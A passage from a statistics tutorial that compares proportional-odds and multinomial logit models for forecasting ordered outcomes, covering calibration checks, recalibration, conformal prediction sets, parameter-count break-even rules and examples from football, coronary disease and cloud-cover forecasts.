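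Calibration needs particular care for draws because their forecast probabilities cover a narrow range. In the running example, no draw probability is above 0.291, so a calibration slope for draws will be less precise than one for home wins.

### Flexible calibration plots

A calibration slope and intercept can miss a curved pattern, such as forecasts that are accurate at both extremes but too low in between. A flexible calibration plot uses a smooth curve instead of a straight line to show the estimated frequency of the event against its forecast probability. If the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, the curve lies on the diagonal.

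Even this plot can miss errors that cancel. In the football example, the forecast chance of a draw is 0.180 both when the home team leads by 200 points and when it trails by 300. If the true frequencies were 0.14 and 0.22, and the data had equal numbers of both kinds of match, the plot would show perfect calibration at 0.180.

Edlinger and colleagues describe a check that can separate such cases. It fits a multinomial logit to the results, using smooth curves of ln(p_j/p_1), the logged ratio of each category's forecast probability to the first category's. For each case, the fitted model estimates the frequency of every category from the whole forecast. The plot shows a cloud of points instead of a single curve, because two matches with the same forecast probability of a draw can have different estimated frequencies of a draw. The estimated calibration index is the average squared distance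 between forecast and estimated frequency. In the version Edlinger and colleagues use, 0 is perfect and 1 corresponds to a model with no predictive ability.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still leave out useful information. In the earlier example with equal numbers of attacking and defensive matches, the shared-slope forecast of 0.31, 0.24 and 0.45 matches the overall frequencies, so every calibration plot looks fine. To find the fault, the forecaster would have to check attacking and defensive teams separately or compare the model's score with that of a model without the shared slope.

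### The trap in a model's own calibration slope

Some analysts check an ordinal model by refitting it with its own linear predictor as the only predictor. If β̂x is the linear predictor from the original fit, the check is

logit P(Y ≤ k) = a_k − b(β̂x)

and a slope b of 1 is supposed to show good calibration. Edlinger and colleagues found that this check is misleading. On the data used to fit the model, b is always 1 and the a_k always equal the original cutpoints. Maximum likelihood has already chosen the best slopes and cutpoints under the shared-slope assumption, so no multiple of β̂x can improve the fit.

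The proportional-odds model's own calibration check can give a slope of 1 even when the real slopes differ greatly between cutpoints, because the check assumes that they are equal. In one large simulation, the check gave slopes of 1.00, while the ordinary calibration slope for the middle category was 0.75. On new data, a slope b below 1 is a sign of overfitting, but the check still cannot detect unequal slopes. Estimating a separate slope for each category or cutpoint can often detect them, even on the original data.

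### The probability integral transform histogram

Forecasters of continuous quantities often check calibration with the probability integral transform (PIT), the forecast cumulative probability of the value that occurred. If the forecasts are calibrated, the histogram of PIT values is flat between 0 and 1.

With ordered categories, each result corresponds to a range of PIT values, from P_{y−1} to P_y. For a home team with a 200-point lead, an away win covers 0 to 0.109, a draw 0.109 to 0.289 and a home win 0.289 to 1. The forecaster can pick a random point in the range or spread the match evenly across it. Both methods give a flat histogram on average if the forecasts are calibrated, and the second adds no random noise.

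If every match has the same forecast, the height of the histogram over each range is the actual frequency of the corresponding result divided by its forecast probability. Suppose the forecast is 0.20 for an away win, 0.40 for a draw and 0.40 for a home win, and the actual frequencies are 0.289, 0.285 and 0.426. The heights are then 1.44, 0.71 and 1.07, and the dip in the middle means there were fewer draws than forecast. A histogram that is higher on the right would mean home teams did better than forecast.

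The histogram is less useful with three categories than with the nine levels of cloud cover, because each result covers a wide range. A flat histogram is also weak evidence of quality, since a forecaster who gives the overall frequencies for every match will also get one.

### Recalibrating the forecasts

A forecaster can often correct poor calibration without refitting the whole model. For yes/no events, Platt scaling estimates a and b in the calibration equation above and uses them to correct the probabilities for new cases. Guan and Tung's complex model needs this step, but their simple model does not. The simple model's calibration slope was 0.98 when they kept refitting it as new games arrived, but 0.81 when they fitted it once and forecast a later period.

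For the proportional-odds model, the equivalent is to estimate a_k and b on new data. This equation is a poor test of calibration, but it corrects well for overfitting or a change in the overall frequencies. With b = 0.8 and the cutpoints unchanged, the forecast for a home team with a 200-point lead changes from 0.109, 0.180 and 0.711 to 0.135, 0.206 and 0.659. The corrected probabilities are always valid, but the slope is still shared across cutpoints.

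Temperature scaling works with any model. It raises every probability to the power 1/T and divides each result by their total, so a temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. With T = 1.2, the same football forecast becomes 0.137, 0.208 and 0.655. If the shape of the forecasts is wrong, the forecaster can instead use the multinomial regression used for the flexible plots, which has more parameters and so needs more data. The data used to fit any of these corrections must be separate from the final test data, or the corrected forecasts will look better than they are.

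### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Some users want a short list of plausible outcomes instead of a full set of probabilities. Conformal prediction produces such lists from any model and guarantees how often they will contain the true outcome, even if the model's probabilities are wrong. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, adapt it to ordered categories as follows:

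1. Fit the model and set aside n cases that played no part in the fitting.
2. Calculate the RPS for each of these cases.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score in position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases, it is the 90th.
4. For a new case, calculate the RPS that each possible outcome would produce, and list every outcome whose score is no higher than the threshold.

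The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with those set aside, meaning that their order carries no information. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest score.

With an invented threshold of 0.30, the football model gives these sets:

| Rating lead | RPS if away win | RPS if draw | RPS if home win | Prediction set |
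|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.862 | 0.398 | 0.007 | Home win |
| 200 | 0.650 | 0.259 | 0.048 | Draw, home win |
| −50 | 0.271 | 0.126 | 0.271 | All three |

The sets of outcomes whose RPS falls below a threshold never have gaps. Moving the outcome from category k to the next changes the RPS by (2P_k − 1)/(K − 1), where P_k is the cumulative probability up to category k. This change is negative when P_k is below one half and positive when it is above, so the RPS falls up to the median category and rises after it. Each set is therefore an unbroken run of categories around the median. A method that ignored the order could include a home win and an away win but leave out the draw.

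Haas and colleagues compared their RPS sets with sets from other methods on medical images, photographs of people of different ages and several tabular datasets. A method that looks for the shortest unbroken run of categories often produced smaller sets, but when the RPS sets missed the true category, they tended to miss by fewer steps. This matters if a large error is much worse than a small one.

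The 90% coverage is an average over all cases, so coverage could be 97% for matches with a clear favourite and 83% for close ones. Later football matches are also not fully exchangeable with earlier ones, because teams and home advantage change, so a threshold from old seasons may give less than 90% coverage in a new one.

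## Ordered or nominal: theory and simulation studies

A forecaster with plenty of past cases can score a proportional-odds model and a multinomial logit on the same cases and keep the better one. The forecaster can also roughly predict the result in advance with a short calculation, using the number of parameters in each model, the number of cases and a guess at how wrong the shared slopes are.

### Counting the parameters

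With Q predictors and K categories, the proportional-odds model has Q + K − 1 parameters and the multinomial logit has (Q + 1)(K − 1), which is Q(K − 2) more.

With Q predictors, the nominal model has Q more parameters than the ordered model for every outcome category beyond the second. A football model that predicts win, draw or loss from the rating lead alone has three parameters in ordered form and four in nominal form. With ten predictors and ten categories, the ordered model has 19 parameters and the nominal model has 99.

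### The price of a parameter

A fitted model's expected log score on new cases is worse than that of the true probabilities for two reasons. The first is misfit. The model may have the wrong form, in which case even its best parameter values give wrong probabilities, and more data cannot reduce this loss. The second is estimation error, which arises because the values estimated from a finite sample differ from the best ones.

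The loss from estimation error has a simple formula. Take a model with one parameter b, whose best value is b*. Close to b*, the expected log score follows a parabola and worsens by ½I(b − b*)², where I is its curvature. If the model is correct, the maximum likelihood estimate from n cases has a variance of about 1/(nI). The average loss is therefore

½ × I × 1/(nI) = 1/(2n)

Estimating the p parameters of a correct model from n observations adds about p/(2n) to its expected log loss. The curvature of the log loss cancels out of this result, so each parameter adds the same amount whether its predictor is strong or useless. According to *An improper estimator with optimal excess risk in misspecified density estimation* (Mourtada and Gaïffas, 2019), no other method can improve on this in large samples.

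If the multinomial logit is correct, the proportional-odds model still forecasts better as long as its misfit is below

Q(K − 2)/(2n)

If both models are somewhat wrong, the same limit applies to the difference between their misfits. Some break-even values are:

| Predictors | Categories | Parameters, ordered and nominal | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 and 4 | 0.005 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
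| 4 | 3 | 6 and 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |
| 11 | 5 | 15 and 48 | 0.165 | 0.0165 | 0.00165 |

In the earlier comparison of scores, a forecaster who wrongly moved 0.08 of probability from the away win to the home win lost 0.020 in log score. With four predictors, three categories and 100 cases, the proportional-odds model can make errors of that size and still forecast about as well as the nominal model. This loss grows with the square of the error, so with 10,000 cases the model can misplace only about 0.008 and still match the nominal model.

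The example of the attacking and defensive football teams illustrates the calculation. With equal numbers of each kind of match, the shared slope has a misfit of about 0.005. Style of play is a single predictor, so the multinomial logit needs one extra parameter, which adds a loss of 1/(2n) for n matches. The two losses are equal at about 100 matches. Above that number, the nominal model should forecast better.

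### The link to AIC

Estimation error also makes a model look better than it is on the cases used to fit it. On average, the fitted parameter values score p/(2n) better than the best values on those cases and p/(2n) worse on new ones. Adding p/n to the average log score on the original cases therefore estimates the score on new cases. Multiplying this estimate by 2n gives the AIC, −2ℓ + 2p.

A single AIC value has no direct interpretation, but Commenges, Sayyareh and colleagues (2008) show in *Estimating a difference between Kullback-Leibler risks by a normalized difference of AIC* that the difference between two models' AIC values, divided by 2n, estimates the difference in their expected log score per case.

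In Harrell's data on 148 patients, the AIC was 4.8 points lower for the proportional-odds model than for the multinomial logit, an advantage of 0.016 per patient on the log-likelihood scale. Estimating the multinomial logit's six extra parameters has an expected accuracy loss of 6/296 = 0.020 per patient on the same scale. Those parameters lowered the deviance by 7.2, but six useless parameters would have lowered it by about 6. The remaining 1.2 points correspond to a misfit of only 0.004 per patient for the proportional-odds model.

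That estimate is very uncertain. Commenges and colleagues also describe how to calculate an interval for the difference between two models when one is a special case of the other. The proportional-odds model is only roughly a special case of the multinomial logit, but their method gives a 95% interval from 0.020 in favour of the proportional-odds model to about 0.030 in favour of the multinomial logit. The AIC favours the ordered model for these patients but doesn't establish which model would forecast better.

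### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula p/(2n) for excess loss assumes a correct model, but the calculation applies it to a proportional-odds model that may be wrong. When the model is wrong, an effective number of parameters replaces p. Mourtada and Gaïffas show that in binary logistic regression this number can be far larger than the actual number of parameters, and that penalising the slopes does not generally fix this.

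*Model Selection Principles in Misspecified Models* (2010) describes a version of AIC with this correction, which Takeuchi derived in 1976. The paper also notes that, in large samples, the corrected criterion is equivalent to cross-validation with the log score. A forecaster who doubts both models can therefore cross-validate them without counting parameters.

The formula is also a large-sample approximation. With 48 parameters and 100 cases, the table's figure of 0.165 is unreliable, because some estimates could easily be infinite. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) derives the sample sizes at which finite estimates become likely in the binary case. The required size can rise faster with the strength of the predictors when the model is wrong than when it is right.

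Misfit is averaged over all cases, so a value of 0.002 could mean a loss of 0.02 for one case in ten and none for the rest. If the affected cases are the ones that matter, such as the sickest patients, the average understates the problem.

### An early dispute over classification

In the 1980s, statisticians debating ordered and nominal models judged them by how often each picked the right category. In *Asymptotic Error Rates Of Classification Procedures When The Response Variable Is Ordinal*, Campbell (1986) set out to measure how many errors a method could avoid by using the order of the categories. The thesis derived error rates from the boundaries at which a method switches from one predicted category to the next, but its equations covered only methods whose boundaries approach the best possible ones as the sample grows. The proportional-odds model's boundaries do not approach them under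 the thesis's assumptions, so Campbell had to leave the model out of the efficiency comparison.

Those assumptions included normally distributed predictors, which suit the multinomial logit. Suppose one predictor has mean μ_k and a standard deviation of 1 among cases in category k. Then

ln[P(Y = k)/P(Y = 1)] = constant + (μ_k − μ_1)x

This is exactly a multinomial logit whose slope is the difference in means. The proportional-odds model only approximates such data, even if the means rise in equal steps from category to category.

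In simulations reported in *Are ordinal models useful for classification?*, Campbell, Donner and Webster (1991) found that ordinal models classified less accurately than the multinomial logit and normal discriminant analysis under a variety of conditions. They concluded that, until further studies showed otherwise, ordinal models should be assumed to have no advantage for classification. A later "revised analysis" reached the opposite conclusion by fitting only models suited to the data. The two results are compatible because using the order can improve classification if the ordinal model has the right form but can worsen it otherwise.

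Neither result shows which model gives better probabilities, because models that make the same classification errors can give different probabilities. If a forecaster doubles the slope in the football example to 1.2 and changes the cutpoints to −1.2 and 0, the most likely result is still an away win when the home team trails by more than 50 points and a home win otherwise, so the classification errors stay the same. But for a home team with a 200-point lead, the model now gives a home win a probability of 0.917 instead of 0.711. If the original probabilities are true, this change worsens the expected log score for such matches by 0.18.

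### Simulations that score the probabilities

Edlinger and colleagues compared the probabilities the two models predicted. They generated data from a multinomial logit in some settings and from a proportional-odds model in others, then fitted both models to each dataset. All seven main settings had four continuous predictors and three outcome categories, so the proportional-odds model had six parameters and the multinomial logit had ten.

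In the multinomial settings, the predictors were normally distributed within each category, as in the formula above. Their means rose across the categories in even steps, such as 0, 0.4 and 0.8, or uneven ones, such as 0, 0.7 and 0.8. The categories were either equally common or contained 55%, 30% and 15% of cases. The proportional-odds settings used the same two splits and a third split, with 70%, 25% and 5% of cases.

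To see how each model performs with almost unlimited data, Edlinger and colleagues fitted it to 200,000 cases per setting. To study overfitting, they drew 200 samples of 100 cases and 200 samples of 500, fitted the models to each sample and tested them on the large data set. Because they knew the true probabilities, they could measure the error in each forecast directly. The table gives the root mean squared error of the category probabilities, with the multinomial logit first and the proportional-odds model second:

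| True model | Category split | n = 100 | n = 500 | n = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinomial, even steps | Equal | 0.104, 0.080 | 0.047, 0.038 | 0.002, 0.012 |
| Multinomial, even steps | 55/30/15 | 0.104, 0.079 | 0.044, 0.038 | 0.002, 0.016 |
| Multinomial, uneven steps | Equal | 0.105, 0.110 | 0.045, 0.082 | 0.002, 0.075 |
| Multinomial, uneven steps | 55/30/15 | 0.101, 0.095 | 0.043, 0.067 | 0.002, 0.058 |
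| Proportional-odds | Equal | 0.108, 0.080 | 0.048, 0.034 | 0.014, 0.003 |
| Proportional-odds | 55/30/15 | 0.103, 0.080 | 0.046, 0.034 | 0.013, 0.003 |
| Proportional-odds | 70/25/5 | 0.100, 0.075 | 0.041, 0.033 | 0.009, 0.002 |

### With almost unlimited data

In the last column, each model is nearly perfect when its form is right. When its form is wrong, the multinomial logit is off by at most 0.014, and the proportional-odds model by up to 0.075. The multinomial logit has four extra parameters that help it approximate the proportional-odds model. Without them, the proportional-odds model approximates the multinomial logit well only when the predictors' means rise in even steps.

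The misspecified multinomial logit gave predicted probabilities that were too moderate, mainly for the middle category, where its calibration slope was 1.38 in the setting with equal categories. The misspecified proportional-odds model was also miscalibrated at both ends of the scale. With uneven steps and equal categories, its calibration slopes were 1.21 for the lowest category and 0.86 for the highest.

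Edlinger and colleagues then looked for settings that made the differences as large as possible. The proportional-odds model's error reached 0.100 in a setting where one predictor had the same mean in the lowest and highest categories and a lower mean in the middle one. In another setting, with four categories, its calibration slope for the second category was −0.08, so its forecasts for that category carried almost no information. The multinomial logit's error never exceeded 0.014 in the extra proportional-odds settings. Shared slopes can therefore fail badly, but these results don't establish how often real data resemble the settings where they do.

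These failures barely affected concordance. In the setting where the proportional-odds model's typical error was 0.075, its concordance was 0.738, against 0.741 for the multinomial logit. The two models ranked cases almost equally well even though they gave them quite different probabilities.

### With 100 or 500 cases

With 100 cases, the proportional-odds model had a smaller error than the multinomial logit in six of the seven settings, including three in which the multinomial logit was the true model. The exception was the setting with uneven steps and equal categories, where the multinomial logit's error was 0.105, against 0.110 for the proportional-odds model. Edlinger and colleagues write that the multinomial logit performed worse than the other models at this sample size, but that is not true of every setting in their table.

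The multinomial logit did badly because it had more parameters to estimate. In the first row of the table, it had 10/6 = 1.67 times as many parameters as the proportional-odds model and 1.69 times the squared error. The p/(2n) rule implies roughly this error ratio when misfit is small.

Calibration was worse when a category was rare. In the 70/25/5 setting, a sample of 100 has about five cases in the highest category. The multinomial logit has to estimate four slopes to separate those cases from the lowest category, while the proportional-odds model uses all 100 cases to estimate each of its slopes. The calibration slope for the highest category was 0.83 for the proportional-odds model and 0.46 for the multinomial logit, which means the multinomial forecasts were far too extreme.

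The proportional-odds model's total error is the square root of the sum of its squared misfit and estimation errors. With uneven steps and equal categories, its error from misfit alone is 0.075. Its estimation error with 100 cases is about 0.080, judging by the settings where its form is right. Together these give 0.110, the error in the table. With 500 cases, the same calculation gives 0.082, which also matches the table.

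The same arithmetic gives approximate break-even sample sizes for the four multinomial settings. With uneven steps, the multinomial logit overtakes the proportional-odds model at about 80 cases if the categories are equally common and at about 120 if they are not. With even steps, the break-even size is about 3,000 cases if the categories are equally common and between 1,500 and 1,900 if they are not. Each model has the same number of parameters in all four settings, so the differences in break-even size come almost entirely from how wrong the shared slopes are.

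The adjacent-category model with shared slopes is an alternative to the proportional-odds model that still uses the order. It is correct when the means rise in even steps, and it has only six parameters. In that case, with 500 cases and equal categories, its error was 0.034, compared with 0.038 for the proportional-odds model and 0.047 for the multinomial logit. But it did worse than the proportional-odds model in every setting where the proportional-odds model was true, so it should be checked just as carefully.

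Another simulation study, *Evaluating the performance of Bayesian cumulative logistic models in randomised controlled trials*, covers 162 scenarios. In some, the treatment's log odds ratio changes by the same amount between successive cutpoints. In others, the treatment has no effect except at the highest cutpoint, where the odds ratio is 1.10 or 1.50. The study examines treatment-effect estimates and does not compare ordered and nominal forecasts, but a forecaster could use the same patterns to test how much misfit a plausible violation of proportional odds causes.

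### Diagnosing coronary artery disease

Edlinger and colleagues also fitted the models to data from 4,888 patients with suspected coronary artery disease, recruited by a clinic in Innsbruck between 2004 and 2008. The outcome has five categories: no disease, a narrowing too slight to count as an obstruction, and obstructive disease in one, two or three vessels. With 11 predictors, the proportional-odds model has 15 parameters and the multinomial logit has 48.

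After correction for overfitting, the concordance was 0.693 for the proportional-odds model and 0.694 for the multinomial logit. The probabilities differed much more:

| Diagnosis | Share of patients | Highest forecast, multinomial | Highest forecast, proportional-odds | Calibration slope, multinomial | Calibration slope, proportional-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disease | 28% | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.12 |
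| Slight narrowing | 33% | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| One vessel | 20% | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Two vessels | 10% | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 1.05 |
| Three vessels | 9% | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The proportional-odds model never assigned slight narrowing a probability above 0.39, because of the cap on middle categories described earlier. The two cutpoints around that category are 1.67 apart, and tanh(1.67/4) = 0.39. The same formula reproduces the limits of 0.29 and 0.23 for one and two vessels.

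Age violates the shared-slope assumption most clearly (P < 0.0001). In a continuation-ratio model with separate slopes, each year of age multiplies the odds of having any disease by 1.08, but among patients with disease, it multiplies the odds of an obstruction by only 1.015. The proportional-odds model uses a factor of 1.06 at every cutpoint, so for old patients it tends to put too much probability on severe disease and too little on a slight narrowing.

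The multinomial logit has the better calibration slope in every category and nearly the same concordance, which is good evidence in its favour. The comparison would be stronger with a log score or an AIC for each model, but Edlinger and colleagues report neither. By the earlier formula, the break-even misfit is 0.0034 with 33 extra parameters and 4,888 patients.

### Which model should be the default?

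Edlinger and colleagues recommend the multinomial logit for most risk predictions with ordered outcomes. They suspect that shared slopes are often wrong in medicine, and they consider severe miscalibration more dangerous than overfitting. If there are too few cases for a multinomial logit, they suggest discussing whether a proportional-odds model is defensible or whether to wait for more data. Gehringer, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe the same trade-off in *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* and point readers to sample-size calculations for the multinomial logit.

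Harrell argues that more flexible models have less bias but considerably more variable estimates. On that view, a forecaster with a modest sample should expect the proportional-odds model to give more accurate probabilities than a more flexible model, even if its assumption is somewhat wrong.

Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides have different amounts of data in mind. The multinomial logit performs better once the number of cases per extra parameter, n/[Q(K − 2)], exceeds 1/(2 × misfit). With a misfit of 0.005, as in the example of attacking teams, the threshold is 100. The number is 25 for Harrell's 148 patients and 148 for the coronary patients, so at that misfit the proportional-odds model would perform better in Harrell's data and the multinomial logit in the coronary data.

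No single threshold works everywhere, because the misfit varies so much. In the multinomial settings that Edlinger and colleagues simulated, the break-even point ranges from about 20 to about 750 cases per extra parameter. Below 20, the proportional-odds model is usually safer, particularly if some categories are rare. Above several hundred, the multinomial logit carries little risk and protects against a bad error. In between, the case for the multinomial logit is stronger if a predictor is known to act mainly at one cutpoint, as age does in the coronary data, or to push outcomes to both extremes, or if the forecaster needs accurate probabilities in the middle categories.

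One of Harrell's simulations shows that the proportional-odds model can estimate slopes less accurately than a model that leaves them free, even with a modest sample. It uses the earlier example with three outcomes and true slopes of 0.44 and 0.81. With 100 people in each group, the root mean squared errors of the two slopes were 0.358 and 0.311 when the model constrained them to be nearly equal, and 0.308 and 0.280 when they were free. The misfit in this example is about 0.007, which puts the break-even point at roughly 70 people in total. A significance test would usually miss this violation with 200 people, so a forecaster who waited for a significant result would often keep the less accurate model.

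Harrell prefers to shrink the separate slopes towards a shared one. With a prior standard deviation of 0.5 for the difference between the slopes, the errors were 0.303 and 0.276, slightly lower than with either a single shared slope or fully separate slopes. A very sceptical prior, with a standard deviation of 0.1, gave errors of 0.335 and 0.295. For these data, almost all of the improvement came from letting the slopes differ, and shrinking them added little.

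## Ordered or nominal: results from real forecasts

By the break-even rule, ordered and nominal models should forecast almost equally well when an outcome has three categories and there are many cases for each parameter. The ordered model should forecast better when there are more categories and fewer cases. Football and weather forecasts test both predictions.

### Six hundred European club matches

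Csurilla and Csató (2026), in *Match forecasts in UEFA club competitions*, fitted both kinds of model to the same football data. They forecast 600 Champions League and Europa League matches, 238 from 2023/24 and 362 from 2024/25. They measured the clubs' strength only once per season, before it began. One measure was the difference between the clubs' Elo ratings on 1 September. The other was the difference between the logarithms of their squads' market values in the previous season, as estimated by Transfermarkt users.

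Both models also included the competition, the stage of the competition, whether the home club played at its own ground and whether the pandemic restricted the crowd. Csurilla and Csató fitted them to all earlier matches since 2020/21, which gave 794 matches for the first season's forecasts and 1,032 for the second's. Their ordered model was a probit and their nominal model a multinomial logit, with these results:

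| Measure of strength | 100 × RPS, ordered probit | 100 × RPS, multinomial logit | Log score, ordered probit | Log score, multinomial logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 19.729 | 19.761 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
| Squad value | 19.533 | 19.524 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Both, in one model | 19.539 | 19.579 | 0.926 | 0.929 |
| Plain average of the two forecasts | 19.431 | 19.452 | 0.923 | 0.925 |
| Weighted average of the two forecasts | 19.480 | 19.505 | 0.925 | 0.927 |

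The ordered probit has the better RPS in four of the five rows, but the largest gap in 100 × RPS is 0.040, or 0.2% of the score. The rows use the same matches and much the same information, so they are not five independent results. Csurilla and Csató tested differences between sets of predictors within the ordered probit, but not the gap between the two models. For example, adding squad values to a model with Elo ratings improved 100 × RPS by 0.190 (standard error 0.075), about six times the gap between the ordered and nominal models with Elo alone.

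Including any measure of strength mattered far more. A forecast that used the historical frequencies of the three results for every match scored 23.068, more than three points worse than every model in the table.

The log scores are close to what we would expect from the parameter counts. With Elo as the measure of strength, the ordered probit has five slopes and two cutpoints, and the multinomial logit has 12 parameters. With this much data, five useless extra parameters would worsen the log score by about 0.003 per match, and the multinomial logit's log score was 0.003 worse. With squad values, the two log scores were equal to three decimal places, so the extra parameters may have improved the forecasts enough to offset that loss. Both results could equally be luck, because the differences are so small.

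Ranking the models by their share of correct predictions gives a different order. With Elo as the only predictor, the multinomial logit's most likely result occurred in 339 matches and the ordered probit's in 335, even though the ordered probit had the better RPS and log score.

The models differ in their link as well as in their use of the order, which complicates the comparison. The two links differ mainly in lopsided matches, and these data include some, with Elo differences ranging from −614 to 500 points. An ordered logit would have made a cleaner comparison with the multinomial logit.

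### Why so little separates the models

The running football example can show how close two such models should be. Its invented slope of 0.6 per 100 Elo points is realistic, because converting Csurilla and Csató's probit estimate to the logit scale gives a slope between 0.56 and 0.64.

Suppose that the example's proportional-odds probabilities are true, and that rating leads average zero with a standard deviation of 170 points, about the same as in the European data. A multinomial logit with one predictor has four parameters, enough to match the true probabilities exactly at leads of −170 and 170 points. At other leads, it comes close:

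| Rating lead | Model | Away win | Draw | Home win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −300 | Proportional-odds | 0.711 | 0.180 | 0.109 |
| −300 | Multinomial | 0.684 | 0.215 | 0.101 |
| 0 | Proportional-odds | 0.289 | 0.285 | 0.426 |
| 0 | Multinomial | 0.301 | 0.263 | 0.436 |
| 300 | Proportional-odds | 0.063 | 0.119 | 0.818 |
| 300 | Multinomial | 0.057 | 0.139 | 0.804 |

Averaged over all matches, the multinomial logit's errors raise 100 × RPS by only about 0.011. In a test on 600 matches, the difference between the two models' scores would have a standard error of about 0.020, so the wrong model would often score better. The gap would reach two standard errors only after roughly 8,000 matches, or 21 Premier League seasons. Estimation error would add noise. Gaps of 0.032 in one direction and 0.009 in the other are therefore unsurprising, and they are weak evidence about which form is closer to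 the truth.

A nominal model can also recover the order from the data. In *Predicting the 2026 FIFA World Cup with Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Rezaei and Samadi (2026) fitted a multinomial logit to 20,775 international matches, with the Elo difference and an indicator for neutral grounds as predictors. For each 100 points of rating lead, the log-odds relative to a home win fell by 0.328 for a draw and by 0.629 for an away win.

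The draw's slope is almost exactly half of the away win's, although nothing in the model places a draw between the other two results. The adjacent-category model with a shared slope assumes this even spacing. For this predictor, then, the nominal model estimated the two slopes separately and produced nearly the same result as an ordered model. With 20,775 matches, estimating the extra slope would add almost no estimation error.

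### Elo ratings and the ordered logit

Hvattum and Arntzen (2010) used Elo differences as predictors in an ordered logit, and the recent football papers in this section all cite their work. Elo differences have carried over to these papers more consistently than the ordered logit has. Rezaei and Samadi use Elo differences in a multinomial logit, and Csurilla and Csató use them in an ordered probit.

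Nguyen and Tran kept the ordered logit but made several adjustments to the Glicko-2 ratings, including for margin of victory and squad changes between seasons. The best combination lowered the Brier score by 4.0% compared with the standard ratings. Its RPS was still 2.2% worse than that of probabilities derived from betting odds. They did not compare the ordered logit with a nominal model, so their results don't show which form is better. But both percentages are much larger than the 0.2% that separated the ordered and nominal models in the European matches. A football forecaster with limited time will probably gain more from better predictors than from changing the form of the model.

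### World Cup forecasts built from goals

Several prominent forecasts of the 2026 World Cup predicted the number of goals each team would score, then added up the probabilities of the scorelines that give a win, a draw or a defeat. They did not use an ordered or multinomial logit for match results.

In *Football meets machine learning*, Zeileis (2026) describes one such forecast, by a team that includes Hvattum. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, predicts each team's average number of goals. Two independent Poisson distributions then give the probability that each team scores 0, 1, 2 or more goals. For the opening match, the model predicted an average of 1.9 goals for Mexico and 0.7 for South Africa, which gave a 65% chance of a Mexico win, 21% for a draw and 14% for a South Africa win (Zeileis in Fortune, 2026).

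A goal model respects the order of the results because it derives them from the goal difference. It also uses each team's expected goals, so its forecast can differ between two evenly matched games. If both teams average 1.0 goals, independent Poisson distributions give a draw a probability of 0.31. If both average 1.5, the probability falls to 0.24. A proportional-odds model with the rating difference as its only predictor would give both matches the same forecast.

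Nate Silver's forecasting site, Silver Bulletin, uses this freedom. Its *How we calculate our PELE ratings* (2026) describes two ratings for each team, one for quality and one, called Tilt, for whether its matches tend to have many goals or few. When a draw in the last group match would send both teams through, the model also lowers the expected number of goals in that match by one. With simple Poisson distributions and evenly matched teams, a fall from 2.5 expected goals to 1.5 would raise the chance of a draw from 27% to 37%. A proportional-odds model can't make this adjustment through its linear predictor because of the cap on draws explained earlier.

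Silver Bulletin models goals with a negative binomial distribution instead of a Poisson, which tends to give too few draws and too few lopsided scores. The negative binomial allows more variation, and the site also adds a correlation between the two teams' goals. A model that derives results from goals can therefore get the frequency of draws wrong too, whereas the cutpoints of an ordered logit automatically fit the overall frequency of draws in the data.

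World Cup forecasters have another reason to model goals. They need scorelines to simulate a group table, since goal difference can decide who advances. This does not apply to someone who needs only the probabilities of a win, draw and loss in each match.

The differences between these forecasts come largely from their inputs. RealClearMarkets' *Handicapping Gold Versus Silver In the World Cup* (2026) compares Silver's model with Goldman Sachs's, which used a Poisson distribution for goals, based on Elo ratings. Goldman gave Spain a 25.7% chance of winning the tournament and Silver gave it 18.5%. RealClearMarkets traces that gap to Goldman's reliance on Elo, which rated Spain 52 points above Argentina and 84 above France. Silver's ratings also include the players' market values.

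Rezaei and Samadi scored a goal model and two multinomial logits on the same matches, the 128 played at the 2018 and 2022 World Cups:

| Model | Main predictors | RPS |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | Elo difference | 0.219 |
| Multinomial logit | Elo difference, recent form and goals | 0.217 |
| Poisson goals | Elo difference and recent goals | 0.212 |
| Boosted trees | Elo difference, recent form and goals | 0.215 |

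The goal model has two advantages over the larger multinomial logit. It has nine parameters instead of 18, and it is fitted to the full score of each past match. However, 128 matches is a very small sample. If the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.99, as in the earlier example of a paired test, the gap of 0.005 would be about two standard errors, and fewer if the correlation were lower. The paper does not include an ordered logit, which would have needed ten parameters for the larger set of predictors.

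Rezaei and Samadi also report an RPS of about 0.127 for goal models that add the previous five months' Elo ratings. Such a large improvement from old ratings is hard to believe. One possible explanation is that the monthly rating for the time of the match already reflected some of the tournament's results, although the paper states that all its inputs predate each match. The result is too doubtful to use as a target until someone repeats it with ratings dated to the day.

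### Cloud cover in nine categories

With nine categories, the number of parameters starts to matter. *Machine learning for total cloud cover prediction* compares forecasts at 3,330 weather stations, from one to ten days ahead. It starts with 52 computer forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Fifty begin from slightly different estimates of the current weather, so the differences between them give some idea of the uncertainty. A statistical model then converts the 52 forecasts into a probability for each of the nine levels of cloud cover.

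The study fitted every model separately at each station, using a rolling five-year window to forecast the following year. The test period ran from January 2007 to March 2014 (2,636 days).

The ordered model had seven predictors, including the average of the 50 similar forecasts, the variance of all 52, and the shares of the 52 that predicted a clear or a completely covered sky. Its seven slopes and eight cutpoints made at most 15 parameters per station. The paper's formula, nine plus the number of predictors, gives 16, but the top category needs no cutpoint. Some stations had fewer parameters, because any of the three main cloud forecasts that received a negative slope was removed. The multinomial logit used only six of the predictors, to save parameters, and still had 8 × 7 = 56 parameters per station.

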